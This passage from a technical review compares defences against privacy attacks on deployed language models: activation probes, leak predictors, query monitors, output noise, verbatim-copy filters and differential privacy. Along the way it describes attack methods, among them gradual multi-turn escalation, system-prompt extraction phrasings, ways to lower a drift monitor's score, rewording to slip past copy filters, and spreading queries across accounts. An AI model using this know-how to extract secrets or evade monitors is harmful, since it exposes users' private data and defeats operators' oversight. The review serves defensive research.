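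NeuroFilter was at or near 100% accurate on single messages in all but the first few layers of GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Das and Fioretto wrote the attacks with AutoDAN, a program that repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak to make it more effective while keeping it readable. They ran the harmless messages through the same program so that the probe couldn't separate the two groups by style.

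The way they divided the data makes these results much less impressive. For the insurance scenario, they paired each of 40 attack messages and 40 harmless ones with 200 patient profiles to get 16,000 examples. They then split the pairs, not the messages, 70:30 between training and testing, so each message appears in the training set about 140 times. The test therefore mostly shows that the probe recognises a message it has already seen when the patient changes, and gives little evidence of how it would handle a message with new wording.

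The test also doesn't check whether the probe takes account of who is asking, which is the most distinctive part of contextual integrity. The user in this scenario is always an insurance agent, so the correct label depends only on what the message asks for. A probe that recognised questions about forbidden topics would score perfectly without representing the user's role. A better test, which Das and Fioretto do not report, would have a doctor and an insurance agent ask the same question and check that the probe flags only the agent's.

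### Measuring drift over a conversation

An attacker can also approach a secret gradually, with questions that each look reasonable. To catch this, NeuroFilter records how the activation changes from one turn to the next. If aₜ is the activation after the model has read the conversation up to turn *t*, the activation velocity is

vₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

Das and Fioretto train a second linear probe on these differences. Its weights, w_v, give each turn a score, and the monitor adds the scores up:

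Cₜ = w_v·v₁ + w_v·v₂ + … + w_v·vₜ

They call Cₜ the cumulative activation drift. Suppose an insurance agent has the conversation below and the threshold is 1.5. The scores are invented.

| Turn | What the agent asks | Score for the turn | Cumulative drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The date of the hospital visit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Which department treated the patient | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Whether the patient had been there before | 0.5 | 1.0 |
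| 4 | Whether the earlier visits were routine | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | Which medicine the patient took afterwards | 0.5 | 1.9 |

No turn scores more than 0.5, but the total passes the threshold at turn 5. In a harmless conversation, the scores might be 0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to only 0.3.

The sum is simpler than it looks, because every activation except the first and last cancels out:

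Cₜ = w_v·(aₜ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the activation at the start of the conversation. If the projection in the example starts at 2.0, it ends at 3.9, so the drift is 1.9. A single jump from 2.0 to 3.9 would give the same total as five small steps. The monitor can't distinguish a gradual attack from a sudden one, and it doesn't need to, but it also doesn't record suspicious turns that later turns reverse.

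That could be a weakness. Suppose the agent returns to the claim form after turn 4 and this lowers the score by 0.6. The drift falls from 1.4 to 0.8, and the question about medicine then raises it to only 1.3, which is below the threshold. A change of subject might not have this effect on a real model, because the earlier questions remain in the conversation and still influence the activation. Adding up only the increases would stop the attacker from lowering the total, but it would eventually flag honest users too. The harmless conversation above has increases totaling 0.6 over five turns, so at that rate it would pass 1.5 by about turn 13.

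An ordinary probe applied to aₜ would also reflect the whole conversation, because the model has processed all of it. Velocity adds a correction for the starting point and weights trained on single steps. Das and Fioretto compared training on steps with training on the total displacement from the start. The step-trained probe caught every attack of a new kind but flagged one harmless conversation, while the displacement-trained probe flagged no harmless conversations but missed two of the new attacks. Das and Fioretto call this comparison preliminary, and differences of one or two conversations are too small to show which method is better.

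### Detection across turns

For the main multi-turn test, Das and Fioretto had GPT-4o Mini play the insurance agent in 20-turn conversations. NeuroFilter caught every attack within three turns on the same three models. On GPT-OSS, it also flagged 10% of harmless conversations at turn 2. A refusal at turn 2 disrupts the conversation even if the score falls afterwards, so operators need to know the share of harmless conversations that ever trigger an alarm.

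NeuroFilter also tests its probe on live attackers that the probe hadn't trained on, including Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. With the original threshold, the probe took up to seven turns to catch all of them. With the threshold at zero, it caught every attack by Crescendo and by GOAT, another automated attacker, within five turns, but one harmless conversation on GPT-OSS then stayed flagged for most of its first ten turns. This is better evidence than the single-message results, because the attackers wrote new messages in a different style. The test is still small, since the data contained 80 conversations and half were used for training, which leaves about 20 harmless ones to test on. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in 20 conversations, its actual false-alarm rate could be up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

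A mosaic attack is harder to spot. The attacker plans a set of questions in advance, each harmless by itself, and combines the answers into something the model would have refused to provide. On a benchmark with 450 such attacks and 450 harmless conversations, NeuroFilter was more than 80% accurate after three turns, and its best accuracy was above 90%. The result held on six models, including newer ones such as Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.8 27B. However, these attacks sought things like criminal advice and hate speech, not private information. Also, if errors are equally common in both groups, a filter with 90% accuracy flags one in ten harmless conversations.

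### Against other guardrails

Das and Fioretto compare NeuroFilter with three alternatives. The first is Llama Guard 4, a language model that Meta trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. The second is a set of agentic firewalls, which are language models that filter an assistant's inputs and outputs using rules drawn from earlier conversations. The third is a probe built from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

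| Test | Guardrail | Attacks missed | Harmless use blocked | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | Sparse-autoencoder probe | 0% | 0.0054% (see below) | 0.055 ms |
| One message | Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 75.7% | 381 ms |
| One message | NeuroFilter | 0% | 0% | 0.055 ms |
| Conversation | Agentic firewalls | 2.5% | 100% | 2,820 ms |
| Conversation | Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 100% | 379 ms |
| Conversation | NeuroFilter | 0% | 0.05% (see below) | 0.063 ms |

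The two tiny percentages are probably fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. With about 20 harmless conversations, a single false alarm is 5%, or 0.05 as a fraction, so a rate of 0.05% is impossible. The autoencoder probe was 99.58% accurate and missed no attacks, so its errors were all false alarms, at a rate closer to 0.5–1%.

The firewalls' figure is 100% because they removed so much information from the patient's record that the assistant could no longer complete any claim, not because they classified every harmless conversation as an attack. Llama Guard flagged every harmless conversation but only 35% of the attack conversations, so reversing its answers would have made it a better detector. It may have been reacting to open discussion of health, which an honest agent has no reason to avoid.

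The autoencoder probe did nearly as well as NeuroFilter but took about four million times as much computation to train. Das and Fioretto trained the autoencoder on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, so it may not have learned many features relevant to insurance claims.

The table lacks an ordinary text classifier trained on the same labelled messages. With only 80 distinct messages, such a classifier might also have scored close to 100%, so the comparison can't show that the activations were necessary. NeuroFilter's speed advantage is more convincing, because it needs only one multiplication and addition for each number in the activation, whereas Llama Guard is a second model that has to run on every message. Llama Guard does stop a flagged conversation slightly sooner (0.55 seconds against 0.63), because it can finish before the larger model has read the message, but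 this advantage applies only to flagged conversations, and most messages are harmless.

### Directions that depend on the context

The most important finding in *NEUROFILTER* may be that a general harmfulness probe is poor at detecting privacy attacks. Das and Fioretto trained one on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 2,000 harmless ones, then tested it on the insurance messages. Its accuracy didn't exceed 65% at any layer of GPT-OSS, and was close to guessing at many of the later layers. This makes sense, because asking about someone's medical history is wrong only for this particular user, not harmful in itself.

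The weights of privacy probes from different settings also had little in common. In a second scenario, an interviewer arranges a meeting and may learn when someone is free, but not what else is in their calendar. Das and Fioretto compared the weights of the insurance and scheduling probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity averaged 0 across the layers of Qwen 2.5 32B. Running the insurance probe on scheduling messages would have been a more direct test, because two probes with very different weights can still classify messages similarly. Still, this result and the failure of the harmfulness probe are fair evidence that an operator can't train one privacy probe and use it everywhere.

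An operator may instead be able to build a probe from reusable parts. Das and Fioretto trained a separate probe for each sensitive attribute, using messages that asked about it and messages that didn't, and then combined the probes into one. The combined probe reached 98.2% accuracy on the insurance messages at its best layer and more than 93.5% at most later layers. A hospital that needs different rules for doctors and insurers could look up the user's role in its login system and switch on only the probes for attributes that role may not receive. The probes would detect the topic, and ordinary software would apply the rule ψ. This is probably more reliable than expecting one direction in the activations to represent the topic, the user's role and the rule together.

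The directions also change when the model changes. Das and Fioretto trained a probe on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. It lost accuracy at most layers, although several later layers still worked well. Other pairs of Qwen models gave similar results. The direction itself seems to have shifted, so Das and Fioretto recommend retraining the probe, whereas resetting the threshold was enough in the earlier work on model updates. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, had much less effect. At 4, 8 and 16 bits per number, accuracy was above 90% at all but the earliest layers of Qwen 2.5 32B and 100% in the middle layers.

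### Predicting a system-prompt leak

Deciding who may see a system prompt is simpler, since usually no user may, but leaks are common. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT in which 92.2% were vulnerable to system-prompt extraction. A leaked prompt can also help with further attacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding assistant Windsurf, where an attacker could use information from the prompt to abuse a web-reading tool and steal configuration files.

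Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I've Decided to Leak*, tested whether a model's hidden states show that it is about to leak its system prompt. They combined 212 public system prompts with 44 attacks, including direct orders to repeat all instructions and requests for a translation. For each combination, they generated one response by always choosing the most likely token and 16 more by random sampling. They labelled the combination as a leak if any of its 17 responses leaked the prompt.

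They counted a response as a leak if its Rouge-L score, which measures how much of two texts matches in the same order, was above 0.46. They then had Qwen 2.5 32B look for leaks that Rouge-L would miss, such as translated or encoded prompts. They checked the procedure against 500 responses labelled by hand.

These labels differ from NeuroFilter's. Every combination in the main experiment was an attack, so the probe had to predict which attacks would succeed. It reads activations at the last token of the user's message, before the model writes a response, from a layer about three quarters of the way through the model. The table gives its AUC on combinations with familiar and unfamiliar parts.

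| Model | Combinations that leaked | Familiar prompts and attacks | New prompts | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 46% | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.904 |

The probe did almost as well on new attacks as on familiar ones. Dong and colleagues kept whole attacks and whole system prompts out of training, which makes this a more demanding test than NeuroFilter's single-message test. But they held out only eight of the 44 attacks, and all 44 came from one hand-written collection. They did not test attacks that develop over several turns.

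The success of one probe across 212 system prompts is consistent with Das and Fioretto's finding that privacy directions depend on context, because the tasks are different. "Reveal your instructions" means much the same thing whether the instructions describe a travel agent or a relationship coach, and it is forbidden in both cases. The medical details an assistant may share, however, depend on the user.

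The direction depended heavily on the layer. When Dong and colleagues applied each probe to the layer just below its own, AUC on new prompts and attacks fell to 0.571, 0.427 and 0.287. The last figure is far enough below 0.5 to show that the direction had partly reversed. An operator who reads the wrong layer could therefore get a detector that ranks safe messages as more dangerous than attacks.

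In a more practical test on Qwen 2.5 7B, they mixed seven attacks that ask for a translated or encoded prompt with ordinary questions.

| Method | Recall (leaks caught) | Precision (alarms that were real) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L of at least 0.4 | 65.9% | 92.4% | 0.769 |
| Rouge-L of at least 0.8 | 45.1% | 100% | 0.622 |
| Second language model reads the responses | 99.5% | 75.4% | 0.858 |
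| Probe on hidden states | 89.1% | 91.0% | 0.901 |

Text matching did badly because a translated prompt shares few words with the original. The second language model's recall is high partly because the same model had helped to label the data. The probe's training data probably included some of these attacks.

The probe's precision would be much lower in normal use. The test contained 1,026 leaks and 3,850 other cases, so a precision of 91% implies about 90 false alarms, or a false positive rate of 2.3%. At that rate, if one message in 10,000 caused a leak, only about 0.4% of alarms would be real. The rate for honest users may be lower than 2.3%, because some of the false alarms could have been failed attacks.

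The labels also limit what the probe can protect. The system prompts averaged 70 words and mostly described a role, such as a mental-health adviser, and a response counted as a leak only if it revealed the prompt's main contents. An attacker may want only the discount code from a shop chatbot's long prompt, and a response that reveals just the code has little overlap with the prompt as a whole. Dong and colleagues' probe was not trained on this kind of leak and might well miss it. A probe specifically for the discount code, built as Das and Fioretto suggest, could be a better choice.

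### Looking for a signal outside the hidden states

Operators can have trouble reading a model's activations even when they own the model. Most operators run language models through an inference engine, a program that processes requests from many users efficiently. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the popular engine vLLM and found that its default interface doesn't return attention weights or the outputs of the components inside each layer. The published code for Dong and colleagues' probe requires those component outputs, so Zhang, Dong and colleagues had to load a second copy of the protected model in different software and process every message twice.

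Their own method, LeakGauge, uses something vLLM does return, the probability the model assigns to each token of a text it reads. LeakGauge adds a sentence after the user's message, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt." It doesn't ask the model to continue from there. It only records how likely the model finds each token of that sentence:

ℓₜ = log P(zₜ | message, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

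Here zₜ is the *t*-th token of the sentence. A very small neural network turns the list of log-probabilities into a risk score. The sentence should be a more likely continuation of an attack than of an ordinary question. If the message is harmless, the engine drops the added sentence and answers as usual, reusing its earlier computation on the message.

Zhang and colleagues tested LeakGauge on eleven models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters. On new attacks against new system prompts, AUC was between 0.944 and 0.991. It did about as well at detecting attempts to extract retrieved documents. Using the opening words of the secret text as the added sentence was less reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, that version's AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.647 when the secret was in Japanese and the sentence was still in English, while the general sentence scored 0.983. An irrelevant sentence about planning a weekend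 trip gave AUCs of 0.64–0.83, so almost any sentence picks up some of the difference between attacks and harmless questions, but one about disclosure picks up much more.

They also connected the score to the hidden states. They computed a vector by subtracting the average activation for failed attacks from the average for successful ones. Adding this vector to the model's activation before it answered generally raised both the LeakGauge score and the amount of leaked text, and subtracting it generally lowered both. LeakGauge therefore seems to measure indirectly at least part of what a hidden-state probe reads directly.

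The next table compares methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues trained or set up each method using one collection of attacks and tested it on another.

| Method | What it reads | AUC | Attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, retrained | the message | 0.927 | 85.4% | 5 ms |
| PIGuard, retrained | the message | 0.961 | 87.2% | 1 ms |
| Attention Tracker | attention weights | 0.985 | 93.1% | 46 ms |
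| Dong and colleagues' probe | hidden states | 0.995 | 94.7% | 71 ms |
| LeakGauge | token probabilities | 0.996 | 96.3% | 10 ms |

Unlike *NEUROFILTER*, this work compares a hidden-state probe with two text classifiers retrained on the same attacks. The classifiers missed 13–15% of the new attacks, while the probe missed about 5%. Signals from the protected model seem to generalise better to unfamiliar attacks than these small classifiers.

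The hidden-state probe's AUC of 0.995 is well above the 0.928 it achieved on the same model in Dong and colleagues' hardest test, probably because the task was easier. Zhang and colleagues count every attack as a positive, whether or not it succeeds, and their main tests take the harmless messages from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions people typed into Google. Telling "Repeat everything in your prompt" from a factual question is easier than predicting which attacks will work, or telling an attacker from an editor who pastes in a contract and asks the model to reproduce one clause exactly.

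The difference in speed comes mostly from the software. Zhang and colleagues say the 71 milliseconds reflect their set-up and not a limit of the method. An operator who modifies the engine to save one layer's activations would avoid the second copy, and the probe's arithmetic would then take a small fraction of a millisecond, as it does in NeuroFilter. A large AI company can make that change, but a small business that runs a standard engine may find LeakGauge much easier to adopt.

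### Watching only the queries

A detector can also work without using the model at all. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which looks for users who keep rewording the same request. A text classifier first blocks obvious attacks. AdvGuard then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if they are similar enough, so repeated attempts form a growing cluster. When a cluster becomes unusually large or tightly linked, a small neural network uses its shape to classify it as an attack or as harmless repetition, such as revising an essay.

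When Nayan and colleagues mixed four kinds of attack with harmless messages, AdvGuard caught 91–100% of the attack messages with a false positive rate of at most 3.4%. On real multi-turn conversations, it caught all of them at about the same false positive rate. The text classifier alone caught 69% of them, so most of the improvement came from analyzing messages together.

They also let two automated attackers interact with the defended system and adjust to its refusals. AdvGuard cut the share of cases in which the attackers recovered the exact system prompt from 73–95% to at most 1%. However, that measure doesn't count partial leaks. In the worst case, when the attacker LeakAgent targeted Qwen 2.5, the average Rouge-L between the real prompt and the recovered text was still 0.52. Dong and colleagues count anything above 0.46 as a leak. The two teams may calculate the score slightly differently,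 but AdvGuard clearly didn't stop LeakAgent from learning a good deal about the prompt.

AdvGuard analyzes a cluster only once it contains 30 messages. Until then, the text classifier is the only protection. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that many attackers won't need 30 attempts. Each of their combinations of attack and system prompt used a single message, and between 37% and 66% of the combinations produced a leak, depending on the model. An attacker can also spread attempts over several accounts, which Nayan and colleagues exclude from their threat model. A hidden-state probe or LeakGauge could replace the text classifier in the first stage, since the classifier is AdvGuard's weakest check.

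## Defences that alter or filter what the model returns

Output-based defences change or check the answers that every user receives, and each one targets a particular attack. They don't need an alarm, whereas a detector gives no protection until the operator acts on its alarms.

### Hiding the gap in confidence

Many membership inference attacks rely on a classifier being more confident about its training records than about other records. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) hides this difference by adding noise to the scores the classifier returns for each class.

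The operator first trains its own membership classifier, which estimates from a set of scores whether the record was in the training data. For each query, MemGuard then looks for the smallest change to the scores that leaves this classifier undecided, with an output of 0.5. The new scores must still add up to 1, and the class with the highest score must stay the same. The operator also sets a budget for the average change, measured by adding up the changes to all the scores and ignoring their signs. If a change exceeds the budget, MemGuard makes it only some of the time:

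probability of changing the scores = min(budget / size of change, 1)

In a hypothetical example, a model labels scans "disease" or "healthy", and the operator's membership classifier rates membership and non-membership as equally likely when the model's top score is 0.80.

| Scan | True scores | Scores returned | Size of change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.34 | disease |
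| New | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20 | disease |

With a budget of 0.34 or more, both scans get identical answers. With a budget of 0.17, MemGuard changes the training scan's scores only half the time. A hash of the input determines whether the scores change, so an attacker who sends the same scan again gets the same answer and can't collect both versions.

Jia, Salem and colleagues tested attacks that were right 58–81% of the time without the defence, compared with 50% for guessing. On a dataset of places people had visited, changing the model's output by an average of about 0.8, out of a possible 2, made every attack no more accurate than guessing.

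### Attacks that need only the label

MemGuard leaves the label alone, and the label also carries information. The model for the location data was right about 100% of its training records and 60.32% of new ones. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the label is correct would therefore be right

½ + (1 − 0.6032)/2 = 69.8%

of the time on a balanced test. This "gap attack" takes one query and ignores the scores, so MemGuard has no effect on it.

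An attacker can learn more by altering the record and watching for the label to flip. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, explain why with a simple two-class model, logistic regression. If the model gives its chosen class a probability *p*, the record's distance from the boundary between the classes is

distance = log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the model's weight vector. If ‖w‖ is 2, the training scan in the example is 1.74 from the boundary and the new scan is 0.42 from it. MemGuard reports 0.80 for both, but it doesn't move the boundary, so the training scan still takes about four times as much alteration to flip.

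Deep networks don't follow this formula exactly, but the attack works on them too. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. The last attack sends 10,000 randomly altered copies of each record.

| Data | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Label, one query | Label, altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 84.0 | 50.0 | 73.9 | 80.3 |
| Shopping records | 86.1 | 50.0 | 67.1 | 87.4 |
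| Locations | 92.6 | 50.0 | 72.1 | 89.2 |
| Census records | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

The two label-only columns are the same with and without MemGuard. These models had small training sets and were heavily overfitted, so the attacks would probably do worse against a model trained on more data. The attacks also need thousands of similar queries to work this well, which a query-pattern detector such as PrivMon could detect.

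When a model withholds its scores, an attacker can estimate them from altered copies of a record. Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *Sampling Attacks*, count how often the model returns each label for these copies and use the shares as scores. In the best case, this attack performed as well as one that sees the real scores.

A language model may return only text, without token probabilities. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes PETAL, an attack that estimates each token's probability from how close in meaning the model's predicted token is to the actual one. PETAL performed about as well as attacks that use the true probabilities, but those attacks are often close to guessing on pretrained models, as the results on MIMIR showed. Hiding the probabilities therefore adds little protection.

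### More noise for confident answers

A recent defence, DynaNoise, varies the noise from query to query. Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, start from the entropy H of the scores, which is low when the model is confident. With *k* classes, they compute

R = 1 − H / log k

noise variance = σ₀²(1 + λR)

where σ₀² is the basic noise level and λ controls how much extra noise confident answers get. In the scan example, R is 0.81 for the training scan and 0.12 for the new one. With λ = 2, the training scan gets about twice the noise variance. DynaNoise adds the noise to the model's raw outputs, divides them by a "temperature" above 1 to make the answer look less confident, and converts the result back into probabilities. Unlike MemGuard, it can change the label.

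| Dataset | Attack accuracy, no defence | MemGuard | DynaNoise | Model accuracy, before and after DynaNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 61–64% | 58–62% | 50–53% | 78.8%, 78.1% |
| ImageNet-10 photographs | 54–60% | 53–60% | 51–59% | 79.6%, 79.6% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 52–57% | 51–54% | 50% | 86.4%, 86.1% |

DynaNoise barely reduces the model's accuracy, but the test probably overstates its protection because the attackers did not adapt to it. One attack called a record a member if its top score was above 0.9, and kept that threshold after DynaNoise had lowered the scores. On SST-2, four of the six attacks fell to exactly 50.00%, as they would if they put every record in the same group. SST-2 has only two classes, so dividing the raw outputs by a temperature moves every score towards 0.5 without changing their order. An attacker could undo this step by lowering the threshold.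 The random noise offers some real protection, but the table doesn't separate its effect from that of the temperature.

Forough and Haddadi say that DynaNoise doesn't defend against label-only attacks. It also draws new noise for each query, so an attacker could repeat a query 100 times and average the answers to cut the noise to a tenth. Forough and Haddadi suggest limiting repeated queries or storing the first noisy answer and returning it again, which would have a similar effect to MemGuard's hash.

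### Looking up each new word

The obvious way to prevent training-data extraction is to stop the model from writing anything that matches its training text. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that does this, MemFree, to test how well it protects against extraction.

Before deploying the model, the operator stores the training data's ten-token strings in a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits, all initially 0. To store a string, the operator runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. A later lookup counts a string as stored if all its positions contain a 1. The filter therefore never misses a stored string, but other strings may occasionally match by chance.

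Whenever the model proposes a token, MemFree looks up the ten-token string that ends with it. If the string is stored, MemFree sets that token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. The invented example below uses four-word strings. The training data contains "Ana Ruiz can be reached at 555 0142", and the model has written "Ana Ruiz can".

| Proposed word | String looked up | Stored? | What happens |
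|---|---|---|---|
| be | Ana Ruiz can be | yes | the model writes "always" instead |
| be | Ruiz can always be | no | kept |
| reached | can always be reached | no | kept |
| at | always be reached at | no | kept |
| 555 | be reached at 555 | yes | the model writes a colon instead |
| 555 | reached at : 555 | no | kept |
| 0142 | at : 555 0142 | no | kept |

The answer "Ana Ruiz can always be reached at: 555 0142" contains no stored four-word string, but it reveals the whole phone number.

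### Near-copies and short secrets

Real models make the same kind of small change. When MemFree blocked GPT-Neo models from repeating the Pile, the models sometimes swapped a word for a synonym, misspelled one or changed the punctuation. The average overlap with the real continuation, on a scale where 1 is identical, stayed around 0.6 for every model size. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked matches of about 150 characters, but its output for ordinary prompts sometimes got past the filter because the model changed capital letters or spacing. Asking for French variable names also got around the filter.

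Leaving rare strings out of the filter creates another gap. MemFree's filter for the 800-gigabyte Pile needs 40.5 gigabytes to store every ten-token string, but only 1.6 gigabytes if it stores only those that repeat. In their main experiments, Ippolito and colleagues stored only strings that appeared at least ten times. This makes sense for licences and famous speeches, which models are most likely to memorise, but it is risky for personal data. Zhang and colleagues could extract most of their invented customer records when the training data contained only three copies of each.

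A newer filter, BloomScrub, is better at finding copies broken up by small changes. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes how it looks up every 25-character string in an answer and joins overlapping matches. For example, 76 matches in a row, each starting one character after the last, form a copied passage of 100 characters. BloomScrub always finds copied passages of at least 25 characters from the texts it stores. But it can miss a phone number, which is much shorter, and it would miss the answer about Ana Ruiz, which shares no 25-character string with the original. Looking up shorter strings would catch more secrets but also block many ordinary phrases.

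*Retracing the Past* (2025) found that near-copies meeting its stricter standard were 96.4–99.7% similar in meaning to the training text. This suggests that blocking verbatim copies hides very little when the text is prose, where the exact words matter less. It doesn't prove that private details survived, because a sentence with one wrong digit in a phone number would probably score almost as high.

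The operator could avoid matching altogether by using a "safe" model trained without the protected texts. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, considers a service that draws *n* answers from such a model and returns the best one. For any passage, or any set of near-copies,

P(returned) ≤ n × P(the safe model writes it in one answer)

The safe model had a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ of writing a typical 50-token protected passage, and choosing the best of 64 answers can raise this to at most about 10⁻⁶⁷. This guarantee is far stronger than a filter's, but the chosen answer can't be better than the best one the safe model writes. The largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks had only 7 billion parameters. The checks matter because choosing among 64 answers can make a leak up to 64 times as likely if the safe model has memorised a passage.

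### Giving many accounts the same randomness

Defences against model stealing try to make answers less useful for training a copy. Some older ones make the answers worse, for instance by returning wrong labels for images unlike the training data. With such a defence, the dermatologist in Barcelona whose unusual scans set off a false alarm in FDINet would get wrong diagnoses instead.

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, leave each answer's quality alone and make the answers less varied across accounts. A language model picks tokens partly at random, using random numbers that depend on a starting value called a seed. Their method, LADS, chooses the seed in three steps:

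1. It assigns the query to a bucket of queries with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many queries from this account have fallen into that bucket, including this one.
3. It computes the seed from the bucket and the count, using a secret key.

If 50 accounts each ask the same maths problem once, they all have a count of 1, so they share a seed and get the same solution. Without LADS, they would probably get many different ones. An account that asks the problem twice gets two different seeds and two independent solutions. For anyone with a single account, every answer should therefore have the same probability as it would without LADS, and repeated answers should be just as varied.

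Under LADS, a thief with many accounts collects a lot of repetition. In the simplest case, where *K* accounts each send *T* queries, the expected gap between the copied model's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the gap is about seven times as large as it would be without LADS.

The measured effect is smaller. Diao and colleagues used Qwen3.5-397B to answer ten versions of each training problem, then trained small models on the answers. They gave versions in the same bucket the same seed 70% of the time, to imitate imperfect sorting. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

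| Copy and test | Before training | Normal answers | LADS answers | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K maths | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, GSM8K maths | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, MATH | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval coding | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

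LADS makes stealing less efficient but doesn't prevent it. The thief keeps more than half of the improvement in every case, probably because each problem still comes with at least one genuine solution.

The defence also depends on accurate sorting. In a test with image generators, the copy's Fréchet distance from real images (lower is better) rose from 8.5 to 29.8 with perfect sorting and fully shared randomness. With 70% correct sorting and partly shared randomness, it rose only to 9.2.

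A thief who knows about LADS could divide the problems among several accounts and send all ten versions of each problem from the same account. No account would need to send more queries, and every answer would have its own seed. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this strategy but think the secret buckets would be difficult to work out. The thief may not need to work them out, since versions of the same problem are likely to share a bucket. However, sending all the versions from one account would make that account easier to catch with a query-pattern detector.

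LADS can't help a classifier that always returns the same label for the same image, because there is no randomness to share. It could also inconvenience some honest groups, such as researchers who use several accounts to measure how much a model's answers vary.

### Limiting the influence of each record

Differentially private training works much earlier, before the model has answered any queries. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

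P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one record hardly changes which models training is likely to produce. δ is a small allowance for exceptions, often about one divided by the number of records. In the usual method, DP-SGD, the operator limits how much each record can change the model's weights at each training step, then adds random noise to the combined change.

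The definition directly limits membership inference. If S contains the results that make an attacker say "member", then

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% can identify at most 2.7% of members. This limit holds for label-only attacks and future attacks, because no later computation on the model can weaken the guarantee. The operator doesn't have to recognise attackers or limit the number of queries. If noise is added to the answers instead, each answer reveals a little more. Under the formula Rahimian and colleagues use for noisy outputs, keeping the same guarantee over 1,000 queries takes 1,000 times as much noise as for one.

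Differential privacy reduces accuracy. Without pre-training on other data, Choquette-Choo and colleagues could match the accuracy of undefended image models only with ε above 100, where the guarantee is meaningless. The guarantee also covers one record at a time, so it protects a phone number that appears in eight records much less than one that appears in a single record.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent model stealing. A thief wants what the model learned from all its records together, such as how to solve equations, and training has to preserve that for the model to be useful. If the thief builds the copy only from the model's answers, the privacy guarantee for the original training records also covers the copy. Differential privacy doesn't prevent context extraction either, because the guarantee doesn't cover text in the prompt. A differentially private model could print a discount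 code from its system prompt every time someone asks.

### Where activations could help

A business that rents a model from another company can filter the model's answers without seeing any activations. MemGuard needs only the scores and some known training records, while LADS requires control over the random seeds. None of these defences requires judging whether a user is honest, so they avoid wrongful suspensions.

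Many services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a text filter can catch a leak too late. A filter that looks for ten-token matches can't react until the tenth token, and if the first nine include a phone number, the user has already seen it. The operator can hold back the whole answer until the filter has checked it, but then every user has to wait. The probes for context extraction avoid this delay because they can raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

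Probing activations might also catch some near-copies. Slonski's memorisation probe still worked on text with added punctuation, which would defeat an exact-match filter, but it didn't work on heavily reworded text. A filter and a probe could therefore both miss a loose paraphrase.

The operator could combine the two by using a probe to decide which answers to hold back for a slower, more thorough check. If attacks are rare, a probe with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 1% of answers, nearly all of them harmless. Blocking them all would be unacceptable, but delaying them by a second or two might be acceptable. The slower check could compare meanings as well as exact strings, which may take too much compute to do for every answer. It would not catch attacks that the probe missed, so the operator should still run the exact-match filter, which needs little compute, on all other answers.

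## Defences that look for patterns across queries

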